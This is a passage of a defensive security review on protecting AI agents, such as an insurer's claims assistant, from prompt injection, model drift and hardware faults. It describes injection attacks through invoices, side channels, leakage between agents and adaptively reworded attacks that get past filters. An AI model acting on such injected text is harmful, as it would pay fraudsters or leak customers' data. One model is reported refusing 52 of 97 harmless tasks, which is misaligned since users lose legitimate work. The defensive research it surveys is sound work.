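The privileged model sees only this instruction and a description of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

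```
claim   = read_claim()
policy  = look_up_policy(claim.sender)
account = ask_quarantined("Find the account number", claim.invoice)
cost    = ask_quarantined("Find the repair cost", claim.invoice)

if policy.covers_windscreens:
    request_payment(account, cost)
```

A custom interpreter, written in ordinary code, then runs the plan line by line. When a line requires reading the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and accepts only an answer in the right format, such as a sum of money.

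The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from others. In the insurer's plan, the account number and the repair cost inherit the invoice's untrusted label. If the program subtracted an excess of £75 from the cost, the result would also have that label.

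Before each tool request, the interpreter compares the labels with a set of rules called a security policy. One rule might require an account number to come from the insurer's own list of garages, but allow a cost to come from an invoice if it is under £500. The interpreter can allow the request, refuse it or ask a person.

Willison notes that this division can also protect privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the insurer's own server can do it. The company that hosts the planning model would then never receive the customers' emails or medical letters.

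### The windscreen invoice again

If the fraudster's invoice reaches an assistant built this way, only the quarantined model reads the injected sentence. The privileged model has already finished the plan by then.

| What the fraudster tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second payment or look up another customer | Blocked | The plan contains no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools |
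| Replace the garage's account number | Blocked | The label shows that the number came from the invoice |
| Claim £480 for a £180 repair | Not blocked | The rules let costs under £500 come from an invoice |
| Invoice for a windscreen that never broke | Not blocked | Nothing in the plan checks whether the damage is real |
| Mislead a clerk through a summary of the claim | Not blocked | The labels control actions and do not check whether text is true |

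To pay honest claims, the insurer would change the plan so that the quarantined model returned only the garage's name and ordinary code looked up its account on the approved list.

Nothing in the third and fourth rows breaks a rule. The invoice contains a false statement, and the assistant relies on it for a decision it is allowed to make. If the plan had one branch for repairs under £500 and another for expensive repairs that need an inspection, the stated cost would determine which branch the assistant followed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a failure of CaMeL's protection, because both branches were already in the plan.

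A clerk might believe the same invoice, so the remaining risk is a familiar kind of document fraud. The insurer can deal with it by asking for a photograph or ringing the garage.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues also demonstrated two side channels in CaMeL, their own system. In one, an attacker makes the program stop with an error only when private data meets some condition, and learns something about the data from whether the program stops. Labels do not capture this leak, because no labelled value is sent to the attacker.

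The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, with CaMeL protecting each. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, and injected an instruction into the database. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans correctly. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and added an email to the attacker. The insurer would face the same risk if its assistant sent a written summary of each claim to a separate payments agent.

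Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, multi-CaMeL, that gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, so that text never reaches the receiving agent's planner.

### Two simpler patterns

An insurer might not want to build a special interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several simpler designs, two of which would suit parts of the claims process.

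In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. The insurer's list might contain "send a claim form", "report the status of a claim" and "refer to a clerk". Ordinary code would fill in the details from the sender's own record. An email containing an injection could make the model choose the wrong action, but every action on the list would be safe for any customer to trigger. The model could not answer a question nobody had anticipated, so the design gives up much of what makes a language model useful.

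The map-reduce pattern suits claims with many documents. A model reads each document in a separate call and returns an answer in a strict format, such as a number or yes/no, and ordinary code combines the answers. If one of a customer's ten receipts contains an injection, it can produce a wrong amount for that receipt but can't affect how the model reads the other nine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to job applications. A CV with hidden text telling the model to reject everyone from a rival company could still inflate its own score, but it couldn't lower anyone else's.

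### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 in which an agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. It contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to another account. Testers place an injection in something the agent will read, then check the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent carried out the user's task or the attacker's goal.

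With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who quote these results, add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. If the insurer paid 5p in model fees to process a claim without CaMeL, it would pay about 14p with it.

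Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 combinations of task and attack for each model.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack or protection | Attack success, no protection | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
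| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the most difference to the two models that were easiest to attack. When each agent used CaMeL, all the attacks that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another as text. Even without protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so its results can't show whether CaMeL helped. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against it. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in this test, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

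The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policy, so these results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. At least one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL and so has an interest in its success.

### Input filters and attackers who adapt

An input filter checks for malicious content before it reaches the system. Antivirus programs, for example, compare files with a deny-list of known malware. This works fairly well against copies of an old attack, and malware authors who disguise their code have to keep it working. An attacker can disguise a prompt injection more easily by rewording it, so David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

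Filters can look excellent when tested against fixed attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a filter that uses a second language model to find and delete injected instructions. With GPT-4.1, the filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 54.5 per cent to zero. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are phrases that researchers wrote in advance.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, not including PromptArmor, against injections that a language model revised over only six rounds. The model received a list of past attempts with the number of times each had succeeded, suggested why some had failed, and wrote a new version. It had no access to the defence's code.

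On the older GPT-4o mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let 28.0 per cent of the adapted ones succeed. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording an attack helps little against it because its interpreter checks where a value came from, regardless of how persuasive the surrounding text was.

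One of PIGuard's failures closely resembles the insurer's case. A user asked a banking agent to pay a bill that an attacker had altered. In the standard attack, the bill contained an obvious command to the AI, which PIGuard deleted. The adapted version contained no command, so even a perfect detector of injected instructions would have found nothing to remove. It looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid it.

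The effect also depended on how much the user left unspecified. With no defence and the standard attack, GPT-4o mini carried out the attacker's goal in 43.3 per cent of cases where the user had specified everything, 63.9 per cent where the agent had to find a detail such as the payee in a document, and 87.5 per cent where it had to take the whole action from the document. The last group contained only four tasks, so its exact figure is unreliable, but the order was similar in most of Ma and colleagues' other tests. An insurer that tells its assistant to "deal with whatever the customer asks" takes a greater risk than one that tells it to record the repair cost from an invoice.

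Filters also delete text that the agent needs. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer harmless tasks. PIGuard cut the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion rate from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. The insurer's filter might delete an honest customer's request to pay the garage directly.

### Does separation remove too much?

The main objection to strict separation is that many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. A programmer may ask an agent to follow the installation steps in a file, but an agent that plans everything before opening the file can't do that. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences in their review could not support such tasks. They argue that benchmarks such as AgentDojo don't reveal this problem because, in their tasks, the user's request usually determines what the agent should do.

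Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, not including CaMeL, on GPT-4o mini with tasks in which the next step depended on retrieved text. The two most effective, Progent and Melon, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that supplied a false account number or a false fact for the agent to reason from. Progent, which writes rules for each task and checks every tool request against them, also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed to below 30 per cent. A third defence, Task Shield, made the agent take about three times as long.

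Narisetty and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed to deceive Progent's rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6 per cent. But with Progent, the agent completed only 27.1 per cent of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2 per cent, and made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They tried only one adapted attack, so the study is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

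The amount by which CaMeL reduces task completion varies widely between tests. The reduction was seven percentage points for o3. In AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues also used, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The average reduction for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points, which suggests that better models write better plans. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much slower than filters and prompt changes. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of five models.

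Some of this drop in performance comes from preparation that nobody has done. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's results before it sees them, so somebody must document their format in advance. Somebody must also write the security policies. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each setting. An earlier study had found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. Progent lowered scores by at most seven points on AgentDojo, but both models that Ma and colleagues tested with it on AgentDyn completed fewer than 7 per cent of tasks.

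The objection is therefore serious for a general assistant, which has to handle whatever its user asks for. It is much weaker for windscreen claims, because nearly all of them need the same steps in the same order, and the insurer can write the policy once for thousands of claims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an email and calendar assistant, which they think will very rarely need to choose its actions based on untrusted text. If a customer writes that the garage has closed and another one did the work, the plan won't cover the case, and the connecting program can send it to a clerk.

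### Human approval

Banks and companies have long required a second person to approve large payments, and operating systems require a user's permission before installing a program. Approval also works against prompt injection because, in each case, the person can refuse an action without knowing what caused it.

People stop checking requests carefully when almost all of them are legitimate. If a clerk approves 300 payments a day and one a month is fraudulent, the clerk sees about 6,000 requests for every fraudulent one. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while tired from a flight. Even a careful reader cannot see some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe emails in which an injection hides private data in characters that do not appear on the screen.

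The insurer can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. CaMeL's labels let the interpreter approve a payment to a listed garage by itself and send only the exceptions to a clerk. The approval screen should show the original invoice and the registered account, fetched by ordinary code, rather than the assistant's explanation of the payment, which the injected sentence might also have influenced.

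### Logs and patches

A log doesn't prevent an attack, but it lets an investigator find out what happened and look for other victims. A conventional log might record who logged in and which files they opened, but an investigator would see nothing odd there about the windscreen payment. David C suggests that developers may need to record the model's full input and output along with its tool requests. An investigator could then find the injected sentence in the log and search earlier invoices for similar ones. With CaMeL, the insurer could also record each value's label, so the investigator could immediately trace the account number to the invoice. The insurer would have to protect this log as carefully as the original records because it would contain customers' medical letters and bank details.

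Patching also works well against prompt injection if the flaw is in ordinary code. If the payment tool never checked whether the payee was an approved garage, a programmer could add the check. The programmer would also have to keep the check in later versions, which Bankr's developers failed to do with their block on orders from Grok.

A patch that makes a filter or a model reject the sentence used in one invoice gives much less protection. Further training can make a model more resistant in general, but the fraudster can try another sentence or write a false invoice that contains no instruction.

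## Which safeguards from hardware and software maintenance carry over to AI systems?

When the insurer's programmers change the payment tool, they can keep the old version, test the new one, release it to a few users first, and switch back if something breaks. These practices also help with AI models, but they work best when a program always gives the same answer to the same input and that answer is clearly right or wrong.

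### Version pinning

Pinning means naming the exact release of a library that a program uses, often with a hash of its contents, so that a newer release has no effect until a programmer chooses it. The insurer can pin its fraud model this way because it has the model file. For the claims assistant, the insurer can request a snapshot instead of an alias, and record the system prompt, tool descriptions and settings it tested.

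Providers eventually withdraw pinned snapshots, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the date can depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Pinning therefore gives the insurer time to test a replacement, but does not let it keep the old model forever. Release notes are a limited guide to what the insurer should test, because eight of the nine developers in the study publish them but only two flag changes that affect safety.

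### Regression tests

A regression test runs a program on a stored input and compares the output with the expected result. One run is usually enough for the policy lookup, but the claims assistant may pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. The insurer therefore has to run each test several times and set a maximum failure rate.

Confirming a lower failure rate takes more tests. A model that fails with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so one that fails one time in ten would pass five in a row 59 per cent of the time. The probability drops below 5 per cent once n exceeds about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the insurer therefore needs about 300 passes without a failure, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1 per cent.

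An average score can also hide serious mistakes. Suppose a new version corrects 30 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 test claims and makes 10 new ones. Its accuracy rises by two percentage points, but three of the new mistakes are payments to the wrong account. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for a separate hard limit on each class of critical failure. An operator may weigh wasted staff time against a system's benefits, but no benefit can make up for exceeding a hard limit, such as one on unauthorised payments.

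### Contracts and compatibility gates

Chishti and Oyinloye propose a similar procedure for customers of hosted models. The customer writes a production contract, which is a set of measurable rules for the model's behaviour, and groups its tests by type of risk. A compatibility gate then compares each group's results with the contract and holds the update for review if any group fails. The insurer's contract might look like this:

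| Risk | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable output | 300 ordinary claims | The connecting program can read every payment request |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 settled claims | At most 3% differ from the correct decision |
| Disclosure | 300 replies to customers | None contains another customer's details |
| Prompt injection | 300 altered invoices, with new wordings each time | No request to pay an unlisted account |

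The evidence for the proposal is thin. Chishti and Oyinloye ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, by hand and through the web interface. Database and authentication tasks stayed fairly stable between models, while tasks that required structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python. They set their thresholds by intuition and did not report using the gate on a live service. When a database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next, they suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the failure.

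*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a release gate by deliberately damaging an application's prompts. Removing key safety rules lowered the share of cases that passed the policy checks by 97 percentage points on one set of support tickets and 93 on another, and the gate blocked both versions. A subtler change lowered the share by eight points on one set and two on the other. The gate blocked those versions too, but each set had only 60 cases, so a two-point drop is about one case.

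A quality gate should also check an agent's actions, since the agent could write a perfect reply while requesting the wrong payment. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that records every step the agent takes during a task. Its test questions come from staff use of the product, unusual cases found before release, and hostile requests.

A gate can hold back an update only if the customer chooses when to adopt it. If the insurer uses an alias, the provider may have replaced the model before the tests run. In that case, the insurer can only switch to a fallback, such as using an older snapshot or having its clerks do the work.

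### Gradual release and rollback

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users and watch for crashes. The assistant's mistakes rarely cause crashes, so clerks would have to check its decisions. They would need to check about 3,800 claims from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 2 to 3 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the new version received 5 per cent of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, it would take nearly eight months to process that many.

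A shadow run is faster. Both versions process every claim, but only the old version's requests take effect, and clerks check the claims where the two disagree. The insurer pays roughly twice the model fees during the trial.

Neither method will reveal a new weakness to prompt injection unless someone happens to attack during the trial, so the insurer has to run its own attacks too. A gradual release can also help an attacker. If 5 per cent of emails go to a weaker new version at random, a fraudster who sends 60 emails has a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once.

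Rollback means restoring an earlier version. Whether that helps depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | What the insurer gets back | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful update to the hosted model | The old snapshot, if the provider still offers it | Usually |
| Retraining on wrong labels | The previous fraud model | Yes, although it may be out of date |
| Concept drift | A model trained on even older claims | No |
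| Flipped bits in memory | A clean copy of the weights | Yes, until the fault recurs |
| An injected invoice | A model that may be just as easy to mislead | Rarely |

Restoring a model doesn't recover money already paid out, so during a trial the insurer could delay payments by a day to give clerks time to cancel them. If the assistant keeps notes between claims, injected text may remain in them, so the insurer also has to restore an earlier copy.

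### Signing and attestation

A developer can sign a hash of its weight file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. But criminals can sign malicious models too, so a valid signature is useful only if the insurer trusts the signer.

Attestation applies a similar check to a running machine. The hardware calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash together with a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old signed hash. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes the limitation that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity".

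*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to verify which weights a model is using while keeping them secret. An open-source server runs inside protected hardware, hashes the weights it has loaded, and includes the hash in a signed statement. An auditor can separately run a prompt-injection benchmark on the same weights and certify the score. The customer could then confirm that the score belongs to the model in use without seeing the weights.

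Checking the hash would show whether someone had replaced the fraud model, but it would not detect the 300 windscreen frauds missed each month or the sentence in the fraudster's invoice, because neither changes the model's weights. A benchmark score, even a certified one, applies only to the attacks in the benchmark.

A hash calculated at loading also misses bits that flip later. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models that run on a user's own device, repeats its checks while the model runs. After a set number of tokens, protected hardware chooses a few layers at random and checks each for a watermark. If it checked four of 32 layers each time, the chance of including a particular damaged layer would be 12.5 per cent in one check and 93 per cent over 20 checks. Because it looks for a watermark rather than comparing every bit, it might miss a single flipped bit.

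### Proof against undisclosed updates

If providers published a hash for each snapshot and attested to it, customers would know when the weights had changed. To reveal every kind of change to a hosted model, the attestation would also have to cover the serving software, numerical precision and hidden prompts.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove that an answer is consistent with a particular model and settings, without revealing the model. The provider would publish an identifier that commits it to particular weights, number formats, hidden prompts and a sampling rule. A customer with an ordinary computer could then check a proof that the provider holds a record of a calculation that fits those commitments and leads to the answer received. The proof would still allow a small share of the calculation to break the rules. Earlier methods were too slow for routine use. According to Chauvin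 and colleagues, zkLLM, for example, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a narrower safeguard, a signed record that ties each request to its answer, so the insurer could detect an intermediary that altered either one. The record doesn't show which weights produced the answer.

Customers of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied currently have no such check. The model name returned with each answer is only the provider's claim. Replicate's hashes come closest to one, but a customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

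### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers often run three copies of a component and accept the majority answer. If each copy independently fails 1 per cent of the time, the probability of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. This improvement depends on independence. If some of the failures have a common cause that affects all three copies at once, the benefit shrinks quickly:

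| Share of each copy's failures with a common cause | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

A majority vote among three servers running the fraud model would protect well against faulty hardware, because the servers are unlikely to have the same processor defect. But three copies of the claims assistant would all read the same malicious invoice. Random sampling might make their answers differ, but voting makes the more likely result even more likely. If the injected text succeeds 5 per cent of the time, voting lowers the rate to 0.7 per cent. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, voting raises the rate to 97 per cent.

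Three different models would work better together if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

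Shared errors can also weaken the insurer's regression tests. If the insurer uses a second model to grade the assistant, the grader may accept mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Tests of voting have given mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting gained less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently, and no combination beat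 the best single model.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more favourable study by Ron and colleagues, in which voting among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. These findings can all be true, because voting can outperform the average program and still do worse than the best one. The paper also warns that different company names are weak evidence of independence, since developers train on overlapping data. It recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes.

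### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can look for text that works on several models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Variants of one template succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

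An email that deceived the strongest of the insurer's three models would need to deceive only one of the other two to win the vote. If it had an independent 44 per cent chance of deceiving each, it would win 69 per cent of the time. At 81 per cent, it would win 96 per cent of the time. These figures may be too pessimistic for the insurer, because competitors could see the agent's conversation and adapt attacks from one model to another. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. When an injection misled GPT-5 on a task, it also misled other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent when one misled DeepSeek-R1.

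*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favorable view of voting. It notes that committees of models have made automated judges more resistant to injection, and proves that a vote stays correct if a majority of its members do. An attacker would therefore try to corrupt enough members to prevent a correct majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) suggests letting models take turns writing a single answer, so that one uncorrupted model can correct the others before they finish. In the insurer's case, all three models would read the invoice, so all three might be corrupted.

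The insurer would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as its list of approved garages, than from a third model.

### Known-answer tests for damaged hardware

Tests designed to find changes in a model can also reveal damaged hardware. The insurer could store 500 old claims with their original fraud scores and have the model score the claims again every night. The new scores should match the originals, apart from tiny rounding differences. Changes in customers or prices can't affect them, so a mismatch points to altered weights, new software or faulty hardware. If reloading the model removes the mismatch, the working copy was probably damaged. If the mismatch appears on only one machine, its processor is a likely cause.

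For the same reason, the test can't detect concept drift. It can also miss damage that affects few claims. If a corrupted weight changes one score in 1,000, a random set of 500 claims has only a 39 per cent chance of including an affected one. Running the same 500 again doesn't improve the odds, so the insurer should regularly replace some of the claims. Even then, the test would probably miss a backdoor that responds to a secret signal.

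For a hosted model, Chauvin and colleagues' one-token test plays a similar role. On five small open models, it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, as well as random noise added to all the weights. It is less suited to detecting a single faulty machine. If one of a provider's 100 servers were defective, about one test in 100 would reach it, and the average result would barely change. The test also misses changes that affect only later tokens, and a provider could recognise the test request and treat it differently.

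A provider can check its arithmetic more directly with checksums. Suppose a processor multiplies two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the inputs 5 and 6. The correct results are 17 and 39, which add to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the inputs also gives 56. If the processor returns 38 instead of 39, the totals disagree. If it returns 18 and 38, the errors cancel and the check passes. The check also passes if a weight was already wrong when the processor added the rows, because both totals contain the same mistake.

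*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests a scheme intended to find and correct faults that defeat simpler checksums. Before each set of experiments, the researchers compared results from their GPU with a known correct product, a known-answer test for the hardware. Such tests need to cover more than single flipped bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for over three million computing hours and found that single-bit flips made up only a minority of the bit-flip errors.

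*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes Aritheia, a public tool that has each Nvidia GPU run and evaluate its own numerical checks. Evaluating the results on a second machine would provide stronger evidence, because a faulty chip might also evaluate them incorrectly.

Monitoring ordinary outputs can also help. If a provider divides similar requests at random among its servers and one server produces far more unusual answers than the others, a change in the requests is unlikely to be the cause. Small errors are harder to notice. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training a model. They warn that hardware errors can look like harmless numerical noise, but some of the faults left lasting changes in the model's weights.

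### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. In insurance, the high-risk uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A model that priced health cover for EU customers would count as high-risk, but the claims assistant and fraud model probably would not if they handled only car insurance.

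Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. The latter includes attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). Prompt injection seems to fit paragraph 5.

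Drift fits paragraph 4 less neatly because the paragraph doesn't name it. But the paragraph does cover faults in the environment where a system operates, and the draft discussed in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) already used that wording. That draft also suggested redundancy and backup plans, and required safeguards for systems that keep learning from their own outputs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) reads Article 15 as covering data drift, attacks and component failures together, but assigns them different tests, such as drift detection and simulated attacks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the robustness provisions are still too vague, so a company can't tell from the Act how much drift is acceptable.

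The 2026 amendments separate cybersecurity more sharply from accuracy and robustness. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a rule for products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but it must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

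Monitoring after release covers changes in performance whatever their cause. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an unofficial guide, providers of high-risk systems must collect and review data on how their systems perform in use, and use the results in their risk management. A rise in wrong decisions would therefore need attention whether drift or an attack had caused it.

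These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes substantially. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation doesn't define "substantial".

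A provider could therefore dispute whether replacing a hosted model brings an older product under the Act. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers. A large change in capabilities would require a full new evaluation, measurable drift on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require disclosure within a set time. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations. The amended Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. An insurer that built a health-pricing system on a hosted model could use that agreement to ask for advance notice of updates.

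## Can one kind of threat cause or conceal another?

Advance notice of an update matters for security as well as reliability, because an update can make the results of earlier injection tests invalid. Fraudsters can also cause a model to drift, and an injected sentence can stay in an agent's memory long after the email that carried it is gone. A fault in a chip or a software library can look like bad judgement by the model. An insurer that investigates only one kind of threat may therefore fix the wrong problem.

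### Updates that undo security tests

Newer models don't always resist prompt injection better than older ones. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's injection score, on which higher is better, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 2 to 37 per 1,000 attacks. OpenAI did not call this a regression. Anthropic did report one for Claude Opus 4.8, which its system card calls somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including prompt injection, according to the personal website cozypet. The next model, Opus 5, reversed the decline, and Anthropic says its largest gain in agent safety tests was in resisting injection.

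Safeguards outside the model can hide such a decline. In the browser test that VentureBeat quotes from Anthropic, attacks succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. A customer running the model without them could therefore notice a decline that other users barely noticed.

Models released under one version number can also differ. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts in 20.8 per cent of cases. The rate was similar for the Sol variant of GPT-5.6, but it was 30.4 per cent for the Terra variant and 43.9 per cent for Luna, according to Schneier on Security. An insurer that moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna would have a newer model, but attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often in this test. Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one version to the next. Franco (2026) found this for three Claude models in *Measuring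 the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, although he used a different attacking model against the newest.

The insurer could also weaken the model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on past claims. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can erode a model's safety training.

An update may change both how many attacks work and which ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models trained in the same way were vulnerable to different attacks, and that the differences were larger when the researchers changed the safety data. The study covered jailbreaks on three base models, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection in invoices.

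This is a problem for an insurer that keeps a file of old injections and replays them after each update. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with injections revised over as many as 64 attempts. Success rates rose from between 0.49 and 4.00 per cent to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent. The fixed injections also ranked two of the models in the wrong order:

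| Model | Fixed injections | Revised injections | Revised injections that had to change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |

Replaying old attacks is still worth doing, because some of them work on models that do well on other benchmarks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) took injections from a contest and replayed them on models that the contest had not used. The injections succeeded 22 per cent of the time against GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with at most 0.2 per cent for attacks on other agent benchmarks. They succeeded 32 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, compared with less than 5 per cent for attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark.

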